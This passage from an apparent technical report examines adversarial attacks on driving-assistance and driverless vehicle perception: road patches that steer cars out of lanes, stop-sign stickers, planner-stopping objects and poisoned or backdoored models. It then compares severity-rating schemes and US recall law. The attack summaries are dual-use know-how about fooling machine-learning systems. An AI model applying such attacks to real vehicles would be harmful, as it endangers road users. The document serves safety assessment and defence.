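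The comparison is sensitive to the assumed reaction time. The handbook figure is for a driver who sees a hazard and brakes. Someone with both hands on the wheel may feel it turn and resist within a second. On the constant-acceleration estimate, they would catch the car about 20 centimetres over the line, which could be early enough to avoid a collision. Sato and colleagues instead expect drivers to react more slowly than the handbook figure, because they come to rely on the system.

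A driver could also avoid the problem by taking over before reaching the patch. To see whether people would, the researchers showed 100 online participants pictures from the driver's position. At 2.5 seconds before the car would leave its lane, fewer than 15% said they would take over when the pattern was at either of the two fainter settings, which was no more than for a clean patch. People probably pay more attention to pictures they are asked about than to a real road, so the true share may be lower.

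### Warnings that fail together

Other safety features might alert the driver or brake the car. To test them, the team drove a 2019 Toyota Camry with OpenPilot at about 28 mph toward cardboard boxes placed just outside its lane. They fed the software the false lane positions recorded in simulation rather than putting a patch on the road. The car hit the boxes in all ten attacked runs and in none of the ten normal ones.

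The lane departure warning never sounded, because it uses the same lane detector, which the attack had fooled into detecting that the car was still in its lane. The forward collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, when the car was less than 6 metres from the boxes. The automatic emergency brakes never activated. The researchers attribute this to a cautious design that avoids false alarms. However, cardboard also reflects radar poorly, so the brakes might have worked better with a steel barrier.

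These ten collisions show what happens when nobody intervenes, so they are not a crash rate for supervised cars. The same is true of the study's simulations, in which the car drove over a 70-metre patch and hit a barrier or an oncoming truck every time. The researchers never drove a real car over a real patch. Their closest test used a printed road at one-twelfth scale, where the camera and software produced nearly the intended steering angle under 12 lighting conditions. They also tested only one product, in versions from around 2019.

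The missing lane warning matters beyond this attack. A safety case may count the driver and the warning system as two protections. But if the driver relies on the warning to notice the error, and the same error prevents the warning, neither may work.

### What drivers do

Experiments with alert test drivers are weak evidence of how someone would react after watching a car steer itself correctly for an hour. Sato and colleagues cite a 2019 simulator study of Tesla's Autopilot in which 40% of drivers failed to react in time to avoid a crash 6.2 seconds after the system stopped working. The road patch needed about a seventh of that time to move a car to the edge of its lane. If 6.2 seconds is too short for so many people, the exact reaction time in the patch study may not matter much.

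A fatal crash near Mountain View, California, in March 2018 happened the same way, without an attacker. A Tesla Model X using Autopilot steered out of its lane into the paved triangle between a highway and an exit ramp, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had neither braked nor steered away. It blamed the system's limits, the driver's overreliance on Autopilot, and his distraction, probably by a game on his phone.

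A carmaker that relies on supervision has to plan for the drivers it actually has, including the tired and distracted ones, so such a crash shouldn't be blamed only on one careless person. Cameras that watch drivers' eyes can increase the share who are looking at the road, which shortens N in the condition above. Because the cameras can't lengthen C, they help more with a misread speed limit than with a car that leaves its lane in under a second.

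Supervision is better treated as the probability that the driver will correct an error than as a yes or no. In the earlier example of the mud-triggered backdoor, drivers corrected nearly every lane shift, but some cars still left their lane. Controllability ratings, covered in the next section, express the same kind of estimate in coarser steps.

### Stopping as a fallback

Designers of a driverless vehicle have to give it a safe way to respond when it can't continue, usually by stopping, at the side of the road if possible. The standard SAE J3016 calls this stopped state a minimal risk condition. A stationary car can't run into anyone, its perception errors matter much less, and staff at a control centre can take their time looking at the camera images. A Level 3 car first prompts a human to take over, but only when the system detects that something is wrong. Neither the stickers nor the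 road patch would trigger that prompt.

Stopping can minimise risk without eliminating it. Suppose a driverless car stops in a motorway lane just beyond the crest of a hill, and a driver coming over the crest at 65 mph first sees it 100 metres ahead. With a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, the driver covers 73 metres before braking. Hard braking at 6 metres per second squared needs another 70 metres, but only 27 remain, so the driver hits the stopped car at about 51 mph.

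When a car's software decides to stop, the severity depends almost entirely on where the car is. Stopping on a railway crossing endangers the people inside, and stopping across the exit of a fire station endangers people elsewhere who need the fire engines. On a quiet residential street, the same stop causes a delay of a few minutes.

The manoeuvre a driverless car makes after stopping can also hurt someone, as happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over to clear the lane, dragging her about 20 feet. No attacker was involved. Cruise recalled the software in its 950 vehicles the next month.

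Pulling over is normally safer than blocking a lane, but here it was the wrong choice because the car had misjudged the collision. A human driver who had just hit someone would probably have got out to look. A supervising driver corrects the system's driving and also knows things about the situation that the car's sensors don't measure.

### Objects that make a planner stop

If driving software stops the car whenever it is uncertain, an attacker can stop the car by making the software uncertain. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) looks for weaknesses of this kind in planning software. It assumes that the attacker can only put harmless-looking objects in or near the road, such as cardboard boxes left beside it.

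The study's tool, PlanFuzz, searches for arrangements of objects that make the planner stop or give up its route without good reason. Like the hazard-boundary search described earlier, it measures how close each attempt comes to triggering such a decision. It found nine previously unreported weaknesses in three planners from open-source driving systems. The researchers then studied some of them further in simulation and with data recorded from real vehicles.

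Unlike the projected pedestrian, the box is really there, and the perception software may have its size and position right. The planner's error is treating a box off the road as a reason to stop. Programmers have to change the planner's rule, but if they loosen it too far, the car may fail to stop for something that matters.

*Too Afraid to Drive* treats needless stops mainly as a loss of service for robotaxis and delivery vehicles, which is fair for most streets. But the attacker chooses where to leave the box, and could leave it on the far side of a blind bend. As with tampering, the share of roads where a stop is dangerous is then a poor measure of the risk.

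A supervising driver removes much of this problem. If the car stops for a cardboard box on the verge, the driver can press the accelerator and carry on. A driverless car may wait until a remote operator answers or somebody moves the box, and several cars with the same rule may queue behind it. But if the first sign of trouble is a sudden stop in fast traffic, the supervising driver may react no faster than the driver behind.

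### The same flaw in two vehicles

Removing the driver doesn't make every flaw more serious, because driverless vehicles usually carry more equipment. Sato and colleagues note that they commonly use lidar and detailed maps, which driver-assistance systems generally did not at the time. A map of the lanes could expose a false bend, and a map of speed limits could do the same for the 85 mph sign. These checks have to be tested on the vehicle, since the Tesla stopped for a television even though it had depth sensors.

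The judgments in the table are based on each flaw's likely consequence on public roads. The entries for driverless vehicles are inferences, because all the tests of production cars described above used driver-assistance systems.

| Flaw | With a supervising driver | With no driver |
|---|---|---|
| Wipers start in dry weather | Minor | Minor |
| Speed limit read as 85 instead of 35 | Usually correctable, though less so by a distracted driver | A safety problem unless a map or another check limits the speed |
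| Car stops and waits for a harmless object | Mostly a nuisance | A safety problem wherever a stationary car is dangerous |
| Car brakes hard for a projected image | A safety problem for traffic behind | The same, unless another sensor overrules the camera |
| Car leaves its lane within a second | A safety problem | The same, unless a map or another sensor catches it in time |

The second and third flaws are safety problems only when the car has no human driver. Each develops slowly or leaves the car standing, and each has an obvious remedy that only a person can apply. A missed stop sign is also not a safety problem when a driver can still read the sign and has room to brake. The last two flaws are safety problems with or without a human driver, because the driver has too little time to react or the danger falls on somebody else.

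This matters most when a company reuses a component. A camera model built for a driver-assistance system may later go into a driverless one, along with old reports that were closed because the driver could take over. That reason no longer applies without a driver, so the safety team has to reopen each report.

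## How is a flaw rated for severity and urgency?

A safety team that reopens an old report has to decide how serious the flaw is and how soon to deal with it. Several published rating schemes can help, but they were designed for different decisions. Some help engineers decide how carefully to develop a part before the car goes on sale, while others help an organisation choose which software patch to install first. The same flaw can therefore rank at the top of one scale and near the bottom of another.

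In this invented example, a printed sticker makes a camera model miss stop signs. A driver-assistance car and a driverless taxi both use the model, and on a test track both sometimes cross the stop line when the sticker is on the sign. The ratings that follow are illustrations, and a real team would need evidence for every input.

### Integrity levels in ISO 26262

Engineers who follow ISO 26262 combine severity, exposure and controllability into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. They first place the hazard in a class on each scale:

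- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 (practically impossible) to E4 (high probability).
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

They then look up the level in a table. It runs from A, the lowest, to D, the highest. Below A is QM, for "quality management", which means that ordinary quality procedures are enough. Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, reproduce the table in a study for the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. For a hazard rated S3, the table gives these levels:

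| Controllability | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | QM | QM | A | B |
| C2 | QM | A | B | C |
| C3 | A | B | C | D |

When no class is zero, the table's rating depends only on the sum of the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

A car that misses a stop sign can kill a cyclist, so the sticker flaw is S3 in both vehicles. If both meet stop signs with crossing traffic on nearly every trip, the exposure is E4. Most attentive drivers would see the sign and brake, so the driver-assistance car gets C2 ("normally controllable"). The taxi has no driver, so it gets C3. The three ratings add up to 9 for the driver-assistance car, which makes the flaw level C, and 10 for the taxi, which makes it level D.

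The difference matters because the level sets how rigorous development must be under the standard. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) gives an example from error-handling design. At level C, the standard highly recommends only graceful degradation (keeping a reduced service going after a fault). At level D, it also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy, such as a separate way of detecting the sign.

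The C2 rating depends on the driver watching the road. Becker and colleagues rated each hazard of a lane-centring system twice, once for an engaged driver and once for a disengaged one. If the system steered too little to keep the car in its lane, the hazard was level B with an engaged driver and level D with a disengaged one. If the system actively steered the car out of its lane, the hazard was level D even with an engaged driver.

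They also had little firm evidence on how quickly a disengaged driver recovers. One study they cite found that drivers steered about 0.7 seconds after a warning, while others suggested that drivers take around 10 seconds to return their attention to the road. A car that misses a stop sign gives no warning. A carmaker that can't show that its drivers keep watching the road should therefore use C3, which puts the driver-assistance car at level D as well.

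Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on controllability for driverless vehicles, so they chose C3, the most cautious class. SAE's *J2980_202310 Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) offers a method and worked examples for assigning levels, but only for collision hazards from systems that control a vehicle's motion.

Level A is a low rating, but it covers both a fatal hazard that nobody can control in a very rare situation (S3, E1, C3) and light injuries in a common situation that people can normally control (S1, E4, C2). A safety team should therefore record the three classes along with the letter. Strictly, ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, so rating a sticker this way applies the standard's scale to a flaw outside its scope.

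### Attack feasibility in ISO/SAE 21434

Under ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, an analyst rates the impact of an attack from negligible to severe in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. They also rate the attack's feasibility from very low to high, and combine the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. In the standard's example matrix, a severe impact gives a risk value of 2, 3, 4 or 5 as feasibility rises from very low to high. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025), which presents a tool for this kind of analysis, uses the same levels.

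The standard leaves the choice of method for rating feasibility to the analyst, but it includes three examples. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, compare them. The most detailed one adds up points for five factors, and more points mean a harder attack:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
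| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The US regulator considers much the same five factors when it judges whether a vulnerability is a safety defect.

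Suppose an expert (6 points) needs five months (17) to design the stop-sign sticker, using public information (0) and an ordinary printer (0). The sign is easy to reach (1). The total is 24, so feasibility is low and the risk value is 3. If the expert then posts the pattern online, anyone can print it and put it up within a day, which lowers the total to 1. Feasibility becomes high and the risk value rises to 5, although neither vehicle has changed.

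The time estimate can have nearly as large an effect. If the expert needed one month instead of five, the total would be 11, and feasibility would be high even before publication. Few analysts could confidently say which estimate is right for an attack that nobody has built yet.

Breier and Hou found the same sensitivity in ratings of physical attacks on a car's electronics. One such attack uses electromagnetic pulses to make a chip skip a security check. It could receive any of the four feasibility ratings, depending on who the attacker was and whether someone had already published the method.

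The standard's two other example methods depend on how the attacker reaches the target. In the simpler one, an attack over a network has high feasibility, one from an adjacent position medium, a local one low, and one that needs physical access very low. The other method uses a formula:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V stands for the attack vector, C for the attack's complexity, P for the privileges it requires, and U for whether a user must act. With physical access, V is 0.20, and the other three multiply to at most 0.556, so E can't exceed 0.91. Any value up to 1.05 counts as very low. Both methods therefore rate every physical attack very low, and its risk value can't exceed 2 even if the attack could kill someone.

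It isn't obvious which attack vector fits a sticker, because the attacker touches the sign but not the car. The simpler method gives a risk value of 2 if the analyst classes the attack as physical and 4 if adjacent. The points method gives values of 3 and 5, so the same sticker can be rated anywhere from 2 to 5 under one standard. A rating is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst also records the method and the assumed attacker.

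*SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard to rate more than 30 published attacks on cameras. Several attacks with stickers or specially made objects had a severe or major impact but were rated low risk overall, because they needed expert skill, special equipment or full knowledge of the model. Some attacks with projectors or lasers were rated high risk because they needed no knowledge of the model.

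Those ratings can go out of date if someone steals the model or publishes the pattern. The final score also depends on how the ratings are combined. Kühr and colleagues multiplied impact by feasibility, each on a scale of 1 to 4, and scaled the product to a maximum of 5. This method gives a severe but very hard attack a 1, compared with a 2 in the standard's example matrix.

### CVSS scores and their safety metric

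Security teams in many industries use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to score software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. Its base metrics describe the vulnerability itself, including how an attacker reaches the system and how much control the attacker gains. One known fault of version 3.1 is that it ignores possible harm to life, according to *Risk Assessments Considering Safety, Security, and Their Interdependencies in OT Environments* (Hollerer, Sauter and Kastner, 2022).

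Version 4.0 added safety in two places, SecurityWeek reported, citing a statement by FIRST, the association of security organisations that maintains the scoring system. One is a supplemental label that an analyst can attach to a score without changing it. CERT/CC's *Safety* gives the label's definition, which relies on IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic control systems. The label is "Negligible" if a flaw could cause minor injuries at worst, and "Present" if it could cause anything worse. The sticker flaw gets "Present" in both vehicles, as would a flaw that could at worst break someone's leg.

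The other addition is part of the environmental metrics, which an organisation uses to adapt a score to its own circumstances. An analyst can choose "Safety" as the impact if the attack could lead to someone being "predictably injured", according to CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4*. Unlike the supplemental label, this choice can raise the score. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* allows this by counting human safety among the things an attack can affect beyond the vulnerable software.

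Many published scores contain neither addition. The US National Vulnerability Database, where many companies get their scores, rates only the base metrics, according to its own description. A missing safety value does not mean there is no safety impact, according to the specification as quoted in Docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0*, the documentation of a scoring program. A carmaker that imports scores from the database has to add the safety assessment itself.

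A base score can also be high even when the flaw doesn't affect how the vehicle drives. Suppose an attacker can take over a car's entertainment unit from the internet and read the owner's contacts. The flaw scores highly because the attack works from anywhere and gives full control of the unit. But if the unit cannot send commands to the brakes or steering, nobody can be hurt in a crash because of it.

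### SSVC's decision trees

CERT/CC's alternative to a numerical score is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, or SSVC. An analyst chooses answers to a few questions from fixed lists, and a decision tree turns them into a recommended action.

One of the questions, CERT/CC's *Safety Impact*, has four possible answers, which also follow IEC 61508. Physical harm is negligible if injuries are minor at worst, marginal if they are major, critical if one person dies, and catastrophic if several people die. The sticker flaw is critical in both vehicles, or catastrophic if a crash that kills several people is credible.

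The same scale includes operators' ability to keep the system safe. The impact is negligible if the necessary action is well within their abilities and critical if it is beyond them. This resembles controllability in ISO 26262, but an attentive driver can't lower the rating of a flaw that could kill someone, because an analyst has to choose the highest value that any type of harm reaches. CERT/CC also defines an operator as someone professionally responsible for the system, which fits the remote staff of a taxi company better than a person driving to work.

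The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA, has published its own decision tree for government and critical infrastructure. In the guide, CISA (2022) lists four outcomes:

- Track: fix the vulnerability within the normal update schedule.
- Track*: do the same, but watch it more closely.
- Attend: involve supervisors and fix it sooner than normal.
- Act: involve senior leaders and fix it as soon as possible.

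Suppose the sticker pattern is public, which counts as a proof of concept. An attacker can't automate the attack, because someone has to visit each sign. The attack also gives only partial control of the software. If no essential government function depends on the vehicles and the analyst rates the harm to the public as "material", which includes injuries to users, the outcome is Track. It would still be Track if people were already using the sticker on public roads.

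If the analyst instead judges that multiple deaths are likely, the outcome is Track* before any known attack and Attend afterwards. A single death fits neither description of harm. The tree gives poor results for a car because CISA designed it for organisations with many computers to patch. For them, the worst vulnerabilities are often those that attackers can exploit automatically on thousands of machines. A carmaker can use the same method but needs its own questions and outcomes.

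A taxi company would be a deployer in SSVC's terms, and would combine a flaw's safety impact with its effect on the company's own business. CERT/CC's *Human Impact* is inconsistent about how to combine them. If a flaw can kill someone but barely disrupts the company's operations, the human impact is "high" under the written definition but "medium" in the decision table on the same page.

### Microsoft's severity table for AI

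Microsoft's *Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* covers machine learning directly but has no category for physical harm. An adversarial input is "Critical" if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the input only changes the model's output, Microsoft treats it as a content-related issue and assesses it separately. The stop-sign sticker seems to be a content-related issue. Someone could argue that controlling another person's brakes is a privileged action, but the classification does not settle this.

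Stealing a model with confidential weights, by contrast, is rated Critical, so a carmaker that copied the table would rank the theft above the sticker. Poisoned training data is also rated Critical if the model makes decisions that affect other users or produces content for them. A poisoned lane detector and a poisoned music recommender would therefore get the same rating.

These choices suit a company that mostly runs online services, where attacks usually harm customers by stealing their data. Microsoft describes the table as a guideline and reserves the right to classify other vulnerabilities at its discretion.

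### Why the ratings disagree

The table lists the ratings for the hypothetical sticker, assuming its pattern is public and nobody has yet used it on a real road.

| Scheme | Driver-assistance car | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | C, or D if the driver isn't watching | D |
| ISO/SAE 21434, points method | 5 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |
| CVSS 4.0 safety label | Present | Present |
| SSVC safety impact | Critical | Critical |
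| CISA's decision tree | Track | Track |
| Microsoft's AI table | Content-related issue | Content-related issue |

Only ISO 26262 gives the two vehicles different ratings, because it is the only scheme here that can give a lower rating when a person is able to avert the harm. An analyst using ISO/SAE 21434 could consider the driver when rating the impact, but would have to do so deliberately.

A deeper difference is that exposure is rated as if the dangerous situation arises by chance, and attack feasibility as if someone brings it about. Suppose one stop sign stands at the bottom of a steep hill where loaded lorries cross, and an average taxi passes it once in several years. For a random fault, the situation might be E1, which gives level A (S3, E1, C3). But an attacker can choose that sign, and a taxi that reaches it is in no less danger because most taxis are elsewhere.

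For a deliberate attack, the team should therefore rate the situation as if it were common (E4), which raises the level from A to D. This keeps the team from lowering the level because the situation rarely arises by chance, since the attacker doesn't depend on chance. It doesn't imply that attacks are common, because the difficulty of the attack belongs in the feasibility rating.

If the attacker can't choose the situation in which the attack works, some reduction in the rating is justified. For example, a sticker might work only when the sun is low and behind the car. The team can record this as a narrower window of opportunity, though not a much narrower one if those conditions occur every clear evening.

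Many flaws can be triggered both by chance and by an attacker. For example, wet leaves could hide the same part of a sign as an attacker's sticker. The team should rate such a flaw once for each trigger and use the more urgent rating. Averaging the two would make a flaw that happens by accident every week look less urgent just because it is hard to exploit on purpose.

### A decision procedure

A safety team can combine the useful parts of existing rating schemes into a sensible sequence of questions, since no single scheme covers everything it needs. Each question has an assumption to use until someone has the answer.

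1. **Can the model's output affect how the vehicle moves?** This follows the ISO 26262 process as Becker and colleagues applied it, in which analysts identify the vehicle's hazards before they rate anything. If the output can't affect motion, security or privacy staff can take over the report, though they should tell the safety team if the flaw makes another attack easier. If nobody knows, assume that it can.
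2. **Has anyone shown a system-level effect?** The reason for asking comes from Wang and colleagues' stop-sign simulations, in which attacks that often fooled the detector caused no violations. A test without an effect lowers the urgency only for the speeds, settings and software it covered. If there is no test, assume that the effect is possible and arrange one.
3. **How bad is the worst credible harm?** Use the severity classes in ISO 26262, together with CERT/CC's rule that the answer can't be lower than the most severe credible impact. If the flaw affects steering or braking and nobody has studied the possible crashes, assume S3.
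4. **Can anyone avert the harm?** Use the controllability classes in ISO 26262, and rate attentive and inattentive drivers separately, as Becker and colleagues did. Without evidence about what people really do, assume C3.
5. **How feasible or frequent is the trigger?** Use the five factors in ISO/SAE 21434 for attacks and exposure in ISO 26262 for chance. Without evidence that an attack is difficult, assume that it is easy. Without data on chance triggers, assume that they are common.
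6. **How many vehicles are affected?** CISA's question about automation comes closest to this, since it concerns how quickly an attacker can cause many incidents. If the number is unknown, count every vehicle that uses the same model or was trained on the same suspect data.

The carmaker then has to turn the answers into a deadline. It could borrow three of CISA's outcomes and attach conditions that suit vehicles, for example:

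| Answers | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Death or severe injury is credible, nobody can reliably avert it, and the trigger is easy or common | Act |
| The same, but the trigger is difficult and rare | Attend |
| People can reliably avert the harm, or the worst credible injury is light | Track |

If one event could affect the whole fleet at once, such as a malicious update, the outcome should move up a row.

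In the hypothetical sticker example, the flaw in the taxi is rated Attend while only an expert could make the pattern, and Act once the pattern is public. The flaw in the driver-assistance car is rated Track only if the carmaker has good evidence that drivers will stop at the sign themselves.

The larger the fleet, the more reliably drivers have to correct its mistakes. Suppose there are 500 driverless taxis and 50,000 driver-assistance cars, and each vehicle is equally likely to miss a stickered sign. If drivers correct 99 out of 100 misses, the driver-assistance cars still run as many signs in total as the taxis do, even though each car has a lower ISO 26262 level.

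### Assumptions that expire

Breier and Hou use a similar rule for missing evidence in their method for hardware attacks. Analysts can't credit a component with resisting an attack until someone has produced the required evidence. CISA's analysts, by contrast, can't answer "unknown" and instead choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events. CISA acknowledges that this requires reliable historical evidence, which is scarce for attacks on driving models.

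A team that cautiously assumes the worst about every unanswered question will mark most new reports Act, and the label will no longer help the team decide what to do first. Engineers might also rush out a fix that causes a worse problem than the flaw.

The team can reduce both downsides by marking each assumption as provisional, naming someone to replace it with evidence, and setting a deadline. It can start with the question that is quickest to answer and most likely to change the outcome. For a new sticker attack, that may be whether the sticker changes the vehicle's motion at all, which engineers can begin to test in a simulator within days. Finding out how well thousands of drivers supervise their cars could take months.

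If the investigation hasn't produced an answer by the deadline, the cautious rating should stay. Otherwise, the easiest way to lower a flaw's priority would be to leave the investigation unfinished.

### Putting a probability on attacks

A carmaker has limited engineering time, so work on sticker attacks delays work on worn brake sensors. Engineers can often estimate how many people a worn sensor will injure each year. To compare the two problems on the same terms, they also need to estimate how often someone will attack. This is the best argument for using a probability. A team that refuses to state a probability still has to decide which problem to fix first, and that decision relies on an unstated guess, while an explicit number at least lets colleagues challenge it.

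Hollerer and colleagues try to make such estimates less arbitrary in their method for industrial plants. Their indicators of probability are the attacker's skill and resources, the difficulty of the attack, and the number of attacks that one threat makes possible. They add these to indicators of impact to produce a priority score, with more points for a more difficult attack. The score may help to rank problems, but it does not measure the chance of an attack.

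The argument against using probabilities is that attackers respond to what others do. A sticker attack may become far more likely on the day its pattern is published online, whereas brake sensors wear out at the same rate whatever is published about them. Defending against one flaw can also lead attackers to exploit another. Last year's frequency is therefore a poor guide to next year's, and most attacks on driving models have no past frequency to use.

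Feasibility is not a substitute for probability either, because it leaves out motive. Almost anyone can drop a brick from a motorway bridge, yet few people do. Feasibility is also difficult to measure. Breier and Hou cite Schröder and Breier, who studied models for automated driving and concluded that a single value cannot express an attacker's effort. To answer CISA's question about exploitation, its analysts record whether public evidence of attacks exists at the time, rather than forecasting them. They date the answer because it can change.

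A team can often decide whether a flaw is urgent without estimating the probability of an attack. It can measure what happens once a sticker is on a sign, then work out how many attacks would justify urgent action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 affected cars pass a stickered sign before someone removes the sticker. If 20% of them cross the stop line and 1% of those crossings injure someone, each sticker injures 0.2 people on average. A carmaker that treats one expected injury a year as urgent would need to act urgently if it expected five or more stickers a year.

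Security staff may not know whether to expect five stickers or fifty, but the decision is the same either way. If they think the number could be anywhere from one to ten, the estimate does affect the decision, and the carmaker should see the whole range instead of an average that hides the disagreement. The team can also use the threshold to decide what news to watch for. For example, once the pattern is free to download, it would take very few people to put up five stickers.

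## When does the law treat a flaw as a safety defect?

A carmaker can choose its own urgency ratings, but it must follow the law on vehicle defects. In the United States, a manufacturer that learns of a safety-related defect has to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the vehicles' owners, and fix the problem. This process is a recall, even if the fix is a software update that owners don't notice.

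NHTSA counts software, including the data a computer needs to operate, as vehicle equipment. That description seems to cover the weights of a trained model as well as the program that runs it.

### Defect and unreasonable risk

To force a recall, NHTSA must prove that the vehicle has a defect and that the defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety. Much of the law on both points comes from lawsuits against General Motors (GM). The cases' official titles are nearly identical, so lawyers call them *Wheels*, *Carburetors* and *X-Cars*.

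The statute defines a defect as including any defect in performance, construction, components or materials. Starr (1988), the judge in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (*X-Cars*), called this definition "unfortunately, circular". Leventhal (1975) had already set out a more specific test in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (*Wheels*), a case about pickup trucks whose wheels broke. In the first appeal ruling on the statute's notification rules, he held that a vehicle has a defect if it suffers a significant number of failures in normal operation. "Significant" only means more than trivial, and NHTSA doesn't have to explain why the part failed.

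Counting past failures does not help much with a vulnerability that nobody has exploited. For such cases NHTSA relies on a second way to establish a defect, which it described in a September 2016 enforcement guidance bulletin. When engineers know the root cause of a software flaw, NHTSA (2016) wrote, "a defect exists regardless of whether there have been any actual performance failures".

It is uncertain how this applies to a trained model. In ordinary software, the root cause may be a line of code an engineer can point to. With a stickered stop sign, a team can show that the model misses the sign with the stickers and detects it without them, but may be unable to say which of the model's millions of weights are responsible. NHTSA's bulletin doesn't define "root cause". A repeatable test with and without the stickers ought to be enough, because it lets engineers predict the failure before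 it happens on a road. A backdoor is an easier case, because a carmaker that has found the poisoned pictures and the trigger knows the root cause about as well as anyone can for machine learning.

Even a clear defect doesn't require a recall unless the risk is unreasonable, which depends on the harm NHTSA expects. Some hazards qualify almost automatically, however few injuries are expected. NHTSA's examples include vehicle fires and loss of vehicle control. The flaw that let the road patch steer a car out of its lane in under a second arguably belongs in this group.

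### How few injuries are enough

*Carburetors* concerned GM cars from 1965 and 1966. Workers had fitted some carburetor plugs badly, and if a plug came out, petrol could spill onto the engine and catch fire. GM admitted the defect but denied that the risk was unreasonable. At least 665 fires had led to between one and 15 injuries, and many of the cars were no longer on the road. GM's analyst predicted from less than one to three more injuries.

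Wright (1977), in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, accepted those numbers for the sake of argument and still ruled against GM. In his view, even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries was unreasonably large when the hazard was an engine fire and some fires were certain to occur. He also noted that NHTSA had decided several years earlier not to require a notice, largely because GM had wrongly predicted that failures would fall substantially.

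This is a low threshold. With the invented numbers from the previous section, five stickered signs over the remaining life of the fleet would cause one injury on average, which is within the range GM predicted.

But the comparison is weaker than it looks from the arithmetic, because GM agreed that there would be more fires, whereas a carmaker can dispute that anyone will ever put up a sticker. Wright also stressed that the carburetors had never met GM's own standards for assembly, while a model that is sensitive to stickers may have been built just as its designers intended. The law covers defects in design too, so a recall is still possible, but NHTSA would have to argue that the harm will occur, which GM had conceded.

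### The 2016 proposal and the final guidance

In an April 2016 draft of its bulletin, NHTSA (2016) tried to deal with the uncertainty about attackers. It wrote that hackers would foreseeably try to exploit vulnerabilities, so it could consider the probability of an attack before anyone had documented one. It listed five factors for judging that probability: the time since the vulnerability was discovered, the expertise needed to exploit it, how accessible knowledge of the system is, the window of opportunity and the equipment needed.

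All but the first of these closely resemble the factors for attack feasibility in ISO/SAE 21434. The industry standard uses the time an attacker needs, while NHTSA proposed using the time since somebody found the vulnerability. NHTSA didn't explain whether a longer period should make an attack count as more or less likely. It gives attackers more time to prepare, but a year without an attack may mean that nobody is interested.

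After reading 35 public submissions, NHTSA removed most of this material. The table compares the two texts.

| Subject | April proposal | September guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Five factors for vulnerabilities | Listed | Absent |
| Remote access to brakes, steering or acceleration | May be a defect that compels a recall | Absent |
| Known root cause in software | Enough for a defect without any failures | Kept |
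| Failures due to the driver or road conditions | Not defects | Absent |
| Failure to plan for inattentive drivers | No specific rule | May be an unreasonable risk |
| Failure to provide secure updates | No specific rule | May be a defect if it creates a safety risk |

NHTSA said that it would address cybersecurity in later guidance, and that until then manufacturers still had to meet their legal duties on it. The five factors therefore show how the agency was thinking in 2016, but it did not adopt them as its test.

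The new text on inattention weakens a common defence of driver-assistance systems, which is that drivers were told to stay ready to take over. That instruction may not be enough if the carmaker can foresee that a distracted driver will fail to do so.

The main later document, NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles*, finalised in 2022, advises manufacturers to consider attacks on sensors, including modified road signs, jammed lidar and inputs that cause false positives in machine learning. But this advice is voluntary, and the document doesn't explain when such a risk becomes a defect. The 2016 bulletin isn't binding either, although the statute and court rulings behind it are.

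### The Jeep recall

The best-known recall over an attack came before any of these documents. In July 2015, Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* that security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek had taken control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while he was driving it. They got in through the entertainment system's cellular connection. From there they could send commands to other parts of the car, and they cut its transmission on a highway.

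Days later, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. The company said it knew of no injuries, accidents or complaints from such an attack, apart from the demonstration, and there was no record of failures to count.

The company also denied that it had found a defect and said it was acting out of caution, so no court decided whether the law required the recall. The case shows that a demonstrated attack can lead to a recall under NHTSA's scrutiny, but not whether NHTSA could have forced one if the company had refused.

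It would probably have had a strong case, because the researchers could explain each step of the attack, which worked from far away and reached systems that control the car. NHTSA's April 2016 proposal described almost exactly this situation as a possible defect. A sticker attack is harder to fit into that description because nobody gains access to the vehicle.

### An altered sign as a road condition

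A carmaker facing a recall over road signs altered with stickers could argue that the fault lies with the road. NHTSA's April proposal supports this argument, because it required failures to be attributable to the vehicle "rather than the driver or the road conditions". The final guidance omits that sentence, but the omission made little difference to the law because NHTSA had taken the rule from *X-Cars*, a court ruling that agency guidance can't overturn.

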